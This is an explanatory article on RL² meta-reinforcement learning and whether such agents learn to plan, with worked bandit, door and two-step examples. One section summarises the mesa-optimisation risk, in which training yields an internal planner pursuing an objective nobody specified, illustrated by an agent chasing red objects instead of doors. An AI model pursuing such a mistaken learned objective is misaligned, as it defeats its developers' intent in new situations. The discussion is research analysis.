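# What besides scale would make meta-reinforcement-learning agents learn to plan

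## RL², planning and the open question

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents to learn new tasks themselves. RL² is one of its simplest forms. Engineers train a neural network with a memory on many related tasks, rewarding it for success, until the changing activity inside the network works as a second learning procedure. This procedure can pick up a new task in a few attempts without further changes to the network's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections). *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described the method at about the same time. The second paper called it deep meta-reinforcement learning.

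Neither group built a planning procedure into its networks, but such agents might still come to plan, in the sense of working out where different courses of action would lead before choosing one. In *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post for the AI safety company Conjecture, Lee Sharkey wrote that planning would probably emerge as RL² agents grew larger, but that he did not know whether growth would be enough.

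### From reinforcement learning to RL²

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal description, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a rule that assigns rewards. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards in an episode, usually giving later rewards less weight. When the policy is a neural network, training changes the network's weights, which is slow. Duan and colleagues noted that the best Atari-playing systems at the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days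 of continuous play to master a game, while a human player had needed two hours.

RL² uses the slow process as an outer loop whose product is a faster one. The steps are these:

1. The training program draws a task at random from a collection of tasks, the task distribution, and clears the network's memory.
2. At each time step the network takes in the current state, its own previous action and the reward that followed. Duan and colleagues also fed in a flag that marks the end of an episode.
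3. From these inputs and the old contents of its memory the network computes new memory contents, and from those the probabilities of its next action.
4. When an episode ends, the agent starts again in the same task with its memory intact. The whole stay in one task is a trial.
5. After the trial, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights to raise the total reward over the trial. The program then draws another task.

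In symbols, the memory changes by the rule

$$\phi_t = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, \phi_{t-1}),$$

where $\phi_t$ is the memory state at time $t$, $s_t$ the current state, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ the last action and reward, and $\theta$ the weights. Outer learning changes $\theta$. Inner learning changes only $\phi$, while $\theta$ stays as it is. Both 2016 groups used recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier activity back in as input, though as Beck and colleagues point out, any policy that depends on the history of the trial would do.

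Outer learning tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\mathcal{M},\theta)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT}\gamma^t r_t\right]\right].$$

The outer average is over tasks $\mathcal{M}$ drawn from the distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$, and the inner average is over the possible trajectories $\tau$ of a trial on that task. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards slightly. Apart from the average over tasks, this formula differs from the ordinary objective in the upper limit of the sum. The ordinary objective sums reward over one episode of $T$ steps, while this one sums it over all $H$ episodes of the trial. An agent can therefore increase its total reward by exploring in the first episode, if what it learns improves the later ones enough.

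The vocabulary varies between papers. Wang and colleagues gave each task a single long episode and cleared the memory at its end, so in their experiments learning "within the episode" is what Duan and colleagues would call learning within the trial.

### Learning with fixed weights

A two-armed bandit is a gambling machine with two levers, or arms, that pay out with unknown probabilities. It is small enough to work through by hand. In the version that Wang and colleagues labelled easy, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each task assigns these probabilities to the arms at random and gives the agent 100 pulls.

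A network could handle this machine by keeping one number, $m$, in its memory. The number starts at 0. It goes up by 1 whenever the evidence favours arm A, which happens when A pays or when B fails to pay, and down by 1 whenever the evidence favours B. The network pulls A if $m$ is positive, B if it is negative, and either if it is zero. Since the good arm pays nine times as often as the bad one, each observation multiplies or divides the odds by nine, and the odds that A is the good arm stand at $9^m$ to 1. Here are two possible runs with the same weights:

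| Machine | Pull | Arm | Reward | $m$ afterwards | Probability that A is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| First | 2 | A | 1 | 2 | 0.99 |
| First | 3 | A | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| First | 4 | A | 1 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Second (memory cleared) | 1 | A | 0 | −1 | 0.10 |
| Second | 2 | B | 1 | −2 | 0.01 |
| Second | 3 | B | 1 | −3 | 0.001 |

On the first machine, the agent settles on A and keeps choosing it after one unlucky pull. On the second, it has switched to B by the second pull. Averaged over many machines, its expected reward is 0.5 on the first pull, 0.82 on the second and about 0.88 on the fourth, where the maximum is 0.9. All of that improvement comes from changes in $m$. The weights hold only the rule for changing $m$ and acting on it, which outer learning had to find.

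The tally is an illustration, and a trained network may well store something less tidy. But Wang and colleagues found that agents with frozen weights still adapted to new machines. When the experimenters cut off the reward input, performance fell to chance even on the easy machine, as one would expect, since the agents then had no feedback to store in memory.

The agent does not plan in this example. It reads an action off its memory without laying out possible sequences of pulls and comparing where they lead. A learned mapping of this kind, from situations to actions with no comparison of possible futures, is a heuristic policy. Heuristic policies can look far-sighted. In another of the Wang experiments, the agent had five pulls on eleven arms. One arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid at most 1, but its exact payout revealed which arm paid 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first earns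 0.55 on average, while a blind pull among the others earns 1.4. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first anyway and then went straight to the arm that paid 5, for an expected total of 20.55. However, the informative arm kept the same position in every task, so outer learning could have fixed a habit of starting there and then pulling the arm it indicated. The agent would have acquired that habit over thousands of earlier games and could follow it without looking ahead.

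### When inner learning appears

Sharkey listed four conditions under which RL² emerges:

- the agent's observations correlate with reward;
- its observations correlate with its own past actions;
- it has a memory state that persists through time;
- it trains on a distribution of tasks.

The first lets an agent learn to recognise when it is getting closer to something valuable. The second lets it judge whether its own actions brought it there, and memory lets it build up that judgement over many steps. The fourth makes these abilities worth learning, because an agent that only ever meets one task can learn a fixed sequence of actions without working out which task it is in.

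Sharkey's main claim was that ordinary reinforcement learning usually meets all four conditions without anybody intending it. Most games and robotics environments show the agent where it is and how its actions change things. Capable agents generally need memory, and even a network without any can sometimes store information in its environment. Sharkey also argued that a supposedly single task, such as solving one maze, is really a narrow distribution of tasks, because the agent may start from random positions and randomness in its own choices leads it to the same spot by different routes.

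He admitted that this last step was a little pedantic, and it proves less than the others. Beck and colleagues note that the best policy in a standard Markov decision process needs only the current state. An agent that can see its position in a familiar maze therefore gains nothing by remembering which actions earned rewards earlier, even if its starting point is random. According to Duan and colleagues, the pressure toward inner learning exists as long as different tasks call for different strategies and the agent has to infer which task it faces. So the four conditions make an inner learning procedure possible in most training setups, but how much of one develops should depend on how much the tasks differ in ways the agent cannot immediately observe.

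The training tasks also limit what the learned inner procedure can do. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on two-armed bandits with linked arms, where one arm's chance of paying out determines the other's. These agents did worse on bandits with independent arms than agents trained on independent arms. Beck and colleagues consider poor generalisation beyond the training distribution a general weakness of RL².

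Sharkey's broader observation, that the line between RL² and ordinary training is blurred, has held up better. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) describe large general-purpose models that increasingly reproduce behaviour that once required special training schemes. They warn that, without precise measures, it is hard to tell how far this is genuine meta-learning.

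### Two definitions of planning

Traditionally, planning requires a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and a procedure that uses the model to compare possible futures. An agent is model-based if its designers supply a world model. RL² agents that follow the 2016 design are model-free because their designers supply none. If these agents plan, they use a procedure they learned in training, and researchers need some way to recognise it.

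One approach goes by behaviour. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, proposed three signs that an agent is planning effectively:

- It generalises across a huge range of situations. No agent can memorise the value of every chess position, but a planner can search ahead from whichever position comes up.
- It learns from comparatively little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the right move in every situation.
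- It makes good use of extra thinking time, so that its choices improve when it can compute for longer before acting, with no new information.

They chose this approach deliberately, arguing that definitions that require explicit look-ahead describe the mechanism rather than the foresight it produces. They asked whether a definition should rule out calling a deep network a planner if it had been trained to imitate one almost perfectly.

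Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) defined planning by its mechanism in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They call a sequence of potential future actions a plan, and say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent doesn't need a separate world model, as long as it predicts consequences somehow. By this definition, a network that encoded its next ten moves would not be planning if it never evaluated them by their consequences, and neither would one whose good plans had no effect on its actions.

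Both groups studied agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The second group objected that a sufficiently elaborate set of heuristics might also produce the behavioural signs of planning. That objection seems right to me for any individual sign.

This objection has force. The use of extra thinking time is the hardest sign to explain without planning, because a plain lookup would not improve with more time, but a network might also use that time to finish a slow computation that doesn't compare futures. The mechanistic definition matters more for Sharkey's question. He rated the behavioural evidence available in 2023 as pretty weak for this reason, and wanted researchers to look inside similar agents for the planning algorithm itself.

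### Known rules and newly learned rules

Neither definition specifies where an agent's knowledge of its environment comes from. In Sokoban, a push moves a box one square in every level. The levels differ only in layout, and the agent sees the whole layout from the start. Training can therefore store the rules of the game in the weights, and a planning agent only has to apply them to the current board. The same holds for the two-step task, a small decision problem that Wang and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience. The likely location of reward changed from task to task, but the probability of each action leading to each place stayed the same.

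Planning with rules the agent has only just learned is different from planning with rules stored in its weights. If the effects of the four direction keys were shuffled at the start of each task, the agent would first have to press keys to see what they do, remember the results, and then use them to predict where a sequence of presses would take it. Since the weights could no longer contain the rules, they would have to contain a planning procedure general enough to work with whatever rules were in memory.

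Duan and colleagues trained agents on problems of this kind, including random Markov decision processes with ten states and five actions, where every task had new transition probabilities and new average rewards. Over ten episodes, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm they tested. Over 100 episodes, RL² collected 1,913.7, less than the best competitor's 1,973.9. Several of those competitors plan by estimating the rules from experience and computing the best policy for that estimate. RL² roughly matched them, which is impressive but doesn't show that it worked the same way. Duan and colleagues attributed its early lead to its readiness to exploit what it had found so far, at a stage when there were too few observations to estimate the full rules.

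Their other test used mazes that the agent saw only from the inside, with the layout and target fixed throughout each trial. In small mazes, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the agent carried something over, though it occasionally forgot where the target was and went exploring again. We can't tell from the scores alone whether it used a map to plan a route, remembered a path, or had only a rough sense of direction.

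### Learned optimisation and the question Sharkey left open

Sharkey's interest in planning came from an AI safety concern that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had set out in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A planning algorithm fits this definition, and so does the training process that adjusts a network's weights, which they call the base optimiser. If training produces a network that itself runs a search, that network is a second optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser, and it has its own objective that no programmer specified.

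Their example of how this can go wrong is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that learned to pursue red things instead would score perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, it may then navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door. A competent planner with a mistaken objective is more worrying than an agent whose habits stop working, because it can find new and effective ways to pursue that objective in situations it wasn't trained on.

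Whether a system is an optimiser in this sense depends on its internal structure, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no search. By that standard, some RL² agents probably don't qualify. Sharkey counted RL² as a form of learned optimisation because the inner procedure improves the agent's behaviour in pursuit of reward, but the tally that solves the easy bandit hardly searches at all. He wrote that the concern was agents that have learned to search or plan, not RL².

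Sharkey gave three indications that scaled-up RL² would probably learn to plan. Sokoban-playing agents with only weak built-in biases toward planning already showed behavioural signs of it. There is evidence that the human prefrontal cortex, the brain region most closely associated with planning, implements something like RL². And the objective that RL² agents implicitly optimise resembles planning in structure, since it rewards choosing the action that is best across the tasks the agent might be facing. Sharkey found this theoretical argument the most convincing, but he called all three indications weak. He closed the main text of the Conjecture post with "It's still unclear what else, if anything, is required for it to emerge."

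In the original experiments, RL² averaged a total reward of 438.9 on bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, while the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed strategy, achieved 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it reached the Gittins level. The network could represent the better strategy, but training by reward had not found it, which is a reason to ask what besides scale would help.

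## Whether the training objective requires planning

The argument Lee Sharkey found most convincing in the Conjecture post was that the RL² objective is structured like planning. Training would then push the network toward a procedure that compares actions across the tasks it might be facing. If the argument holds, RL² may need nothing more than a network large enough to contain such a procedure.

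### Averaging over possible tasks

The argument rests on a formula that Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) derived in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a theoretical report from DeepMind. For a finite list of possible tasks it reads

$$\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_{\psi}P(a_t\mid \psi,h_t)\,P(\psi\mid h_t).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $h_t$ is the history, meaning all actions and observations before step $t$, with rewards among the observations.
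- $a_t$ is a possible action at step $t$, and $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the agent takes it.
- $\psi$ stands for the hidden facts that define the current task, such as which of several doors has a prize behind it.
- $P(\psi\mid h_t)$ is the posterior probability of a task, that is, how likely the task is in light of the history.
- $P(a_t\mid\psi,h_t)$ is the probability that an expert who knew the task would take the action.

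In other words, the agent takes each action as often as an informed expert would, averaged over the tasks it might be facing. (Sharkey wrote an integral in place of the sum, which covers tasks that vary continuously.)

After each observation, Bayes' rule raises the posterior probability of tasks under which that observation was likely and lowers the probability of those under which it was unlikely. Ortega and colleagues count only observations as evidence, because the agent chose its own actions without knowing the task. Otherwise, an agent that had just walked toward door A could reason that experts do so only when the prize is there, and become more confident that it is there without any new evidence.

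Sharkey sketched how a large RL² agent might compute such an average:

1. It cannot consider every possible world, so it draws a small sample of likely ones from an internal model of the posterior.
2. For each sampled world it works out the best action, probably by predicting the consequences of several.
3. It chooses the action that works best across the sample, giving likelier worlds more weight.

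Monte Carlo estimation uses a random sample instead of computing a full average, and it is often the easiest way to handle a complicated distribution. The sketch looks like planning. However, Sharkey acknowledged that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole average at once, without considering worlds step by step.

### Imitating experts and maximising reward

Sharkey presented the formula as the target of RL² training, but Ortega and colleagues derived it for a different kind of training, in which the network imitates experts. The training program draws a task $\psi$ and lets the agent act in it without revealing $\psi$. At every step the program consults an expert policy for that task and gives the agent the loss

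$$\ell_t=-\sum_{a}P(a\mid\psi,h_t)\log\pi(a\mid h_t),$$

which is large when the agent assigned a low probability to what the expert would do. Since the agent cannot see $\psi$, it must respond in the same way in every task that fits its history. Averaged over those tasks, its loss is

$$-\sum_a\Big[\sum_\psi P(\psi\mid h_t)\,P(a\mid\psi,h_t)\Big]\log\pi(a\mid h_t).$$

A loss of this form is lowest when $\pi$ equals the expression in square brackets, which is the averaging formula.

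An agent can follow the formula exactly through posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling: it draws one task at random according to its current beliefs, then acts as the expert for that task would. Ortega and colleagues state that this is optimal for predicting the experts' actions but not for collecting reward. It also requires knowing the best policy for every training task in advance. RL² has no such experts, and its outer learning instead adjusts the weights to raise total reward over a trial.

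Imitation doesn't always produce this kind of averaging. Duan and colleagues had their network copy the Gittins strategy for bandits, and that strategy used the same observations as the network. The strategy's choices therefore didn't depend on hidden facts that the network would have to average over.

For training by reward, Ortega and colleagues define the best policy as the one that maximises expected future reward after every possible history. Let $b$ be the agent's belief, meaning its posterior probabilities for all the tasks. The highest expected reward it can still collect from step $t$ to the final step $T$ is then

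$$V_t(b)=\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,\big[\,r(a,o)+V_{t+1}(b')\,\big],\qquad V_{T+1}=0.$$

Here $P(o\mid b,a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$, averaged over tasks weighted by $b$. The immediate reward is $r(a,o)$, and $b'$ is the belief after updating $b$ on the observation with Bayes' rule. If the environment has a visible state, such as the agent's position, $V$ depends on that as well. A policy that always takes the maximising action is called Bayes-optimal.

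The term $V_{t+1}(b')$ has no counterpart in the averaging formula. It includes the value of the resulting belief in the value of an action, so an action can be worth taking purely for the information it brings. That information has no value for the experts in the averaging formula, because they already know the task.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Bayes-optimal solution as reasoning about how beliefs will change with future observations. They treat every possible history as a state in a larger decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Exact solutions exist for only a few special cases, partly because the number of histories grows so quickly. On a two-armed bandit where each pull either gives a reward or doesn't, each pull can extend a history in four ways (two arms times two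 outcomes), so there are 4¹⁰ possible histories after ten pulls, or about a million.

Correcting the objective helps Sharkey's case in one respect, because the recursion over beliefs resembles planning more closely than the averaging formula does. The recursion compares actions by their consequences over a sequence of future decisions. But it only defines which policy gets the most reward, and a network could learn that policy without computing the recursion.

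### A prize behind one of two doors

A small example illustrates both points. A prize with a reward of 1 is behind door A with probability 0.6 and behind door B with probability 0.4. Opening either door ends the episode, and the wrong door gives no reward. Before opening a door, the agent can read a sign that reveals where the prize is, but doing so subtracts 0.1 from its total reward.

Each expert knows whether the prize is behind A or B and opens the right one immediately. No expert would give up reward to read the sign, so the averaging formula assigns zero probability to reading it.

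| Way of choosing | First action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging formula | A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 |
| Always open the likelier door | A | 0.60 |
| Recursion over beliefs | Read the sign | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| Fixed rule: read the sign, then open that door | Read the sign | 0.90 |

The recursion works backward from the end. An agent that has read the sign is certain to get the prize, so its belief is worth 1. Reading the sign is therefore worth 0.9, after subtracting the penalty of 0.1. Without reading the sign, opening A is worth 0.6 and opening B is worth 0.4. The averaging formula does worse than always opening A because it sends the agent to B, the less likely door, 40% of the time.

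Sharkey's sketch fits neither calculation exactly. If the agent works out the best action in each sampled world and then takes the action most likely to be best, it opens A and earns 0.6. If it instead predicts the value of every action in each world and averages the results, reading the sign scores 0.9 and the agent makes the right choice, but for a bad reason. The prediction for each world assumes that the agent will know which world it is in from then on, whatever it does now. If there were also a blank sign that reduced the reward by 0.05 when read, its averaged prediction would be 0.95, so the agent would prefer it to the useful sign and keep reading it. The recursion scores the blank sign at 0.85, because the agent would still have to give up reward to read the useful sign afterwards.

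The averaging formula also fails to describe at least one trained RL² agent. In the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, an informed expert would go straight to the best arm, but the trained agent first pulled the arm that revealed which one was best. One would expect this behavior from training by reward.

Maximising reward does not require planning either, as the last row of the table shows. An agent that always reads the sign and opens the door named on it earns 0.9, the most possible in this task, without predicting or comparing anything. If trial and error in training produced this habit, the comparison of possible futures in effect happened during outer learning, and the trained agent only carries out the result.

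### When a stored rule is enough

Ortega and colleagues call this kind of saving amortisation. Training does a large computation in advance and stores the result as a rule that is quick to apply. They illustrate it with a network that predicts tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences, but the order doesn't matter, so a predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails, and there are eleven such pairs. If the coin has landed heads $n_H$ times in $n$ tosses and every bias was equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next toss is $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$. A network with 20 memory cells, trained on sequences of ten tosses, developed memory states whose pattern closely resembled the grid of possible counts. It had learned to update its predictions without storing a separate response for every sequence.

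Most tasks don't compress so well. In the worst case, according to Ortega and colleagues, no two histories call for the same response, and the number of responses a network must learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial. A procedure that computes each response when the agent needs it would then take far less space than a table of stored responses. This is probably the best version of Sharkey's argument, but it depends on more than the objective. The tasks must be too varied for stored rules, the network must be unable to store more rules, it must be able to run the more compact procedure, and training must be able to find that procedure.

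Ortega and colleagues conclude, in Sharkey's favour, that a slow learning system with enough data and computation can learn both a model of its environment and an entire reasoning procedure. Their worked examples support this for Bayesian updating, where the network learns what to believe, but don't include a network that learned to search through future actions. Their analysis also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which they call a very strong assumption. Whether training does so depends on the network's inductive biases, its memory and the optimiser, among other things.

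### Matching the optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough to calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They trained recurrent networks, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits. The networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from that of the Bayes-optimal solutions. The researchers compared predictions directly, but compared bandit agents by the reward they collected, since several policies can be optimal. Separate training runs differed early on and then converged on the same behaviour.

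To compare the agents' internal workings, they used simulation, an idea from computer science. They trained a small network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, then checked whether the second agent produced the same outputs as the first when started from the translated state. In a bandit with two outcomes, for example, the optimal agent's memory consists of counts of the successes and failures on each arm. If the translator can turn the trained agent's activity into those counts, and the optimal agent then acts as the trained agent did, the optimal agent can simulate the trained agent.

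The match was good in this direction, but when the trained network had to simulate the optimal agent, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more information than they need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may store them as different states, so the counts can't be translated into a single network state.

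Even before training, the networks' memory states translated fairly well into those of the optimal agent on the bandit tasks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect. A large random recurrent network tends to map each history to a different state, so a capable translator can recover almost anything from that state. A good match between states is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the comparison has to rely mostly on the match between outputs.

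Even a perfect match would not have been evidence of planning. Ten of the fourteen tasks involved only prediction, so there were no actions to plan. On the bandits, the optimal agent chose the arm with the highest Gittins index, a score that depends only on that arm's own record. The researchers calculated these scores beforehand, and all the looking ahead was part of that calculation. During play, the agent only updated its counts and picked the arm with the highest score, so a network that copied it exactly would have a very good stored rule.

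Agents trained on the same objective can also learn different strategies if their capacities differ. Binz and Schulz trained RL² agents on two-armed bandits with ten pulls while limiting how much information their weights could hold, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They then fitted a statistical model with three influences on choice to the agents' behaviour. Agents with 1 to 100 nats chose noisily according to each arm's estimated average payout. Behaviour that resembled posterior sampling became steadily more prominent between 100 and 10,000 nats. From about 1,000 nats, agents also slightly favoured the arm they knew less about.

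So the averaging formula may describe the behaviour of some reward-trained agents after all, at least on bandits. Each pull of a bandit brings both reward and information, so an agent can learn a good deal without exploring deliberately. However, the statistical model included only those three influences, and none of them was the full Bayes-optimal strategy. It could show which simple strategy the agents resembled most, but not how they computed their choices.

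### How far ahead the objective counts reward

In the door example, the agent recovers, within the same episode, what it loses by consulting the sign. In many tasks, exploring helps only in later episodes, so whether it increases the training objective depends on the span over which the objective sums reward. Norman and Clune (2024) built several tasks of this kind for *First-Explore, then Exploit*. In one, Ray Maze, the agent is in a random maze with three goal locations. Each goal has a 30% chance of being a treasure, with a reward of 1, and is otherwise a trap, with a reward of −1. The agent can trigger only one goal per episode, and it plays four episodes in the same maze.

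Visiting an unknown goal reduces the agent's reward by 0.4 on average. If the goal is a treasure, the agent can return to it in every later episode, which adds an average of 0.3 per episode. If the objective counts only the current episode, the visit is therefore worth −0.4. Counting one later episode raises the value to −0.1, counting two raises it to 0.2, and counting all three later episodes raises it to 0.5. The agent has the same maze and the same information in every case, but with the two shortest spans the best policy is to avoid unknown goals.

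RL² sums reward over the whole trial, so its objective favours exploring in this maze. The agents that Norman and Clune trained nevertheless learned to spin on the spot, which earned them no reward. The researchers trace this failure to early training. Exploration increases reward only if the agent then uses what it found, and agents do so unreliably at that stage.

Their Dark Treasure Rooms, grids that the agent cannot see, make the threshold easy to calculate. Finding a new object lowers reward by 1 on average, but knowing where it is lets a perfect player earn an average of one third more in each later episode. If an agent explores in the first of a trial's ten episodes and uses its find properly in half of the other nine, exploring adds 0.5 to its total. If it does so in only a quarter of them, exploring subtracts 0.25. Training then discourages exploration, and an agent that stops exploring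 finds no good locations to practise returning to. It stays stuck with a poor policy even though a much better one exists under the same objective.

Norman and Clune's alternative trains two policies that share most of one network. The exploration policy is trained to produce episodes that improve results in the following exploitation episode, regardless of the reward earned while exploring. The exploitation policy is trained to maximise reward in its own episode. After training, the researchers test different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. The table shows mean total reward for the tasks where exploring immediately reduces reward, and for versions of two of them where it does not.

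| Test | RL² | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-armed bandit, one arm always pays 0.5 | 56.1 | 127.7 |
| Same bandit, that arm always pays 0 | 117.9 | 128.4 |
| Treasure rooms with costly traps, ten episodes | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Treasure rooms without traps, six episodes | 7.2 | 11.1 |
| Ray Maze, four episodes | 0 | 0.47 |

The two bandit rows give the clearest evidence for the trap. Raising the payout of one arm from 0 to 0.5 only adds reward to the game, but it cut RL²'s total reward by more than half. In four of the five training runs, the final agent always pulled the safe arm. In the treasure rooms, the standard methods still failed after longer training. Two more recent algorithms also failed there, one that infers the task explicitly and one that gives a temporary bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

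The comparison between RL² and First-Explore is less controlled, because First-Explore also used its own training method, which teaches the network to repeat its more successful episodes. First-Explore did better than RL² even where exploring did not reduce immediate reward, so separating the two goals may not explain the whole difference.

First-Explore avoids the trap partly by giving the agent less to work out. The agent is trained to explore in ways that improve the next exploitation episode, not in ways that prepare for later exploration. Norman and Clune illustrate this limitation with someone who has four days to explore a plain and must start from its centre each morning. Walking in a widening spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as searching one quarter thoroughly, but the explorer must then cross old ground on the following days. Searching a different quarter each day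 is a good four-day plan, but First-Explore has no incentive to prefer it. The researchers also determine when the agent should stop exploring, using a test after training, so the agent doesn't make that decision itself. First-Explore may therefore explore better than RL² while planning less.

Agents may not always need to be trained on reward that spans several episodes in order to explore. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) varied how much weight training gave to reward from later episodes, using a pretrained 3-billion-parameter language model as the agent's network. On three-armed bandits, agents kept exploring even when training counted only reward from the current episode. In small grid worlds, which the agent had to cross to reach a goal, leaving out reward from later episodes lowered the average score from 0.670 to 0.408, where 0 is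 random play and 1 is perfect play.

Rentschler and Roberts think that the bandit agents were accidentally doing something close to posterior sampling. The network's estimate of each arm's value varied with irrelevant details of its history, which acted like a random draw from the plausible values. They acknowledge that they have no theory to establish this, and suggest that the effect weakens in longer tasks because values become harder to estimate. The training setup also matters because the agents learned from a fixed set of records of random actions. They never depended on their own exploration for data, so they could not have the problem that Norman and Clune describe.

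Developers have since tried similar adjustments in language agents. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes training that counts reward across episodes, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) includes an option to ignore the reward from exploratory episodes.

A longer span gives an agent a reason to explore, but the agent can explore without planning. In Ray Maze, the best strategy is to try an unknown goal in the first episode, try another in the second if the first was a trap, and return to any treasure it finds for the rest of the trial. If the agent can always reach the goals, this strategy earns 0.64. An agent could follow it as a fixed rule. The rule doesn't include a route through the walls of a new maze, so planning could still help the agent find one.

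## Signs of planning in plain recurrent agents

An agent that follows the fixed rule for Ray Maze would look as though it had planned ahead. People and animals can also make sensible choices from habit rather than planning, and neuroscientists use the two-step task to tell the two apart. The best-known sign of planning in an ordinary RL² agent, a recurrent network trained by reward with nothing added, comes from this task.

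### A reward in the unlikely place

In the version that Wang and colleagues used in 2016, every trial begins with a choice between two actions, here called Left and Right. Left leads to place X with probability 0.75 and to place Y with probability 0.25, and these probabilities are reversed for Right. One place gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The better place changes at random between episodes but stays the same for all ten trials of an episode. The transition probabilities never change. The action that usually leads to the better place yields an average reward of 0.70 per trial, and the other action yields 0.30.

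Suppose an agent goes Left on its first trial, reaches Y, which is unlikely after Left, and gets a reward of 1. A simple model-free learner keeps one value for each action and moves the chosen action's value toward the reward. If every value starts at 0.5 and each update moves the value halfway to the reward, Left rises to 0.75 while Right stays at 0.5, so the learner prefers Left.

A model-based learner credits the place instead. The value of Y rises to 0.75, X stays at 0.5, and the learner uses the transition probabilities to work out what each action is now worth:

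$$Q(\text{Left})=0.75\times 0.5+0.25\times 0.75=0.5625$$

$$Q(\text{Right})=0.25\times 0.5+0.75\times 0.75=0.6875$$

It prefers Right, the more reliable way back to Y. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

| Where Left led | Reward | Model-free learner now prefers | Model-based learner now prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (common) | 1 | Left | Left |
| X (common) | 0 | Right | Right |
| Y (rare) | 1 | Left | Right |
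| Y (rare) | 0 | Right | Left |

The learners behave differently only after rare transitions. Experimenters therefore measure the stay probability, which is how often a subject repeats its previous first choice after each kind of trial.

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 48 memory units on this task. Their training algorithm was model-free, but with its weights frozen after training, the network's stay probabilities followed the model-based pattern. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) reported the same result in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, with transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and eight separately trained networks. They also examined one network's reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and what it then found. The errors that a model-based algorithm would make accounted for 89% of the variation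 in the network's errors, while those of a model-free algorithm accounted for almost none.

### Habits that resemble plans

The 2016 paper includes a less exciting explanation, which its authors suspected was correct. It came from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which reports simulations of several artificial agents on two-step tasks. Two of them produced the model-based pattern without predicting where any action would lead.

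One of them, the reward-as-cue agent, uses how the last trial ended as a signal for the next choice. It learns four habits: go Left after a reward in X or a failure in Y, and Right after a reward in Y or a failure in X. These match the choices in the model-based column of the table. The other, the latent-state agent, uses all the trials so far to estimate which place currently pays better, and has a fixed habit for each answer.

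In the 2016 task, the latent-state strategy reduces to the tally that solved the easy bandit. The tally goes up by 1 when X gives a reward or Y doesn't, and down by 1 when Y gives a reward or X doesn't. The agent goes Left if the tally is positive and Right if it is negative. As in the bandit, each observation changes the odds by a factor of nine whichever place the agent visits, so exploring gains nothing. The tally earns as much reward as any strategy can, including one that plans. The transition probabilities mattered only during outer learning, when the agent had to learn to go Left if X is good.

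A network trained on this task thus could not earn more reward by planning. Akam and colleagues found a similar result in their own simplified task, where common transitions occurred on 80% of trials and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 swapped every 50 trials. Their latent-state agent did about as well as their planning agent, which won a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the simple model-free learner.

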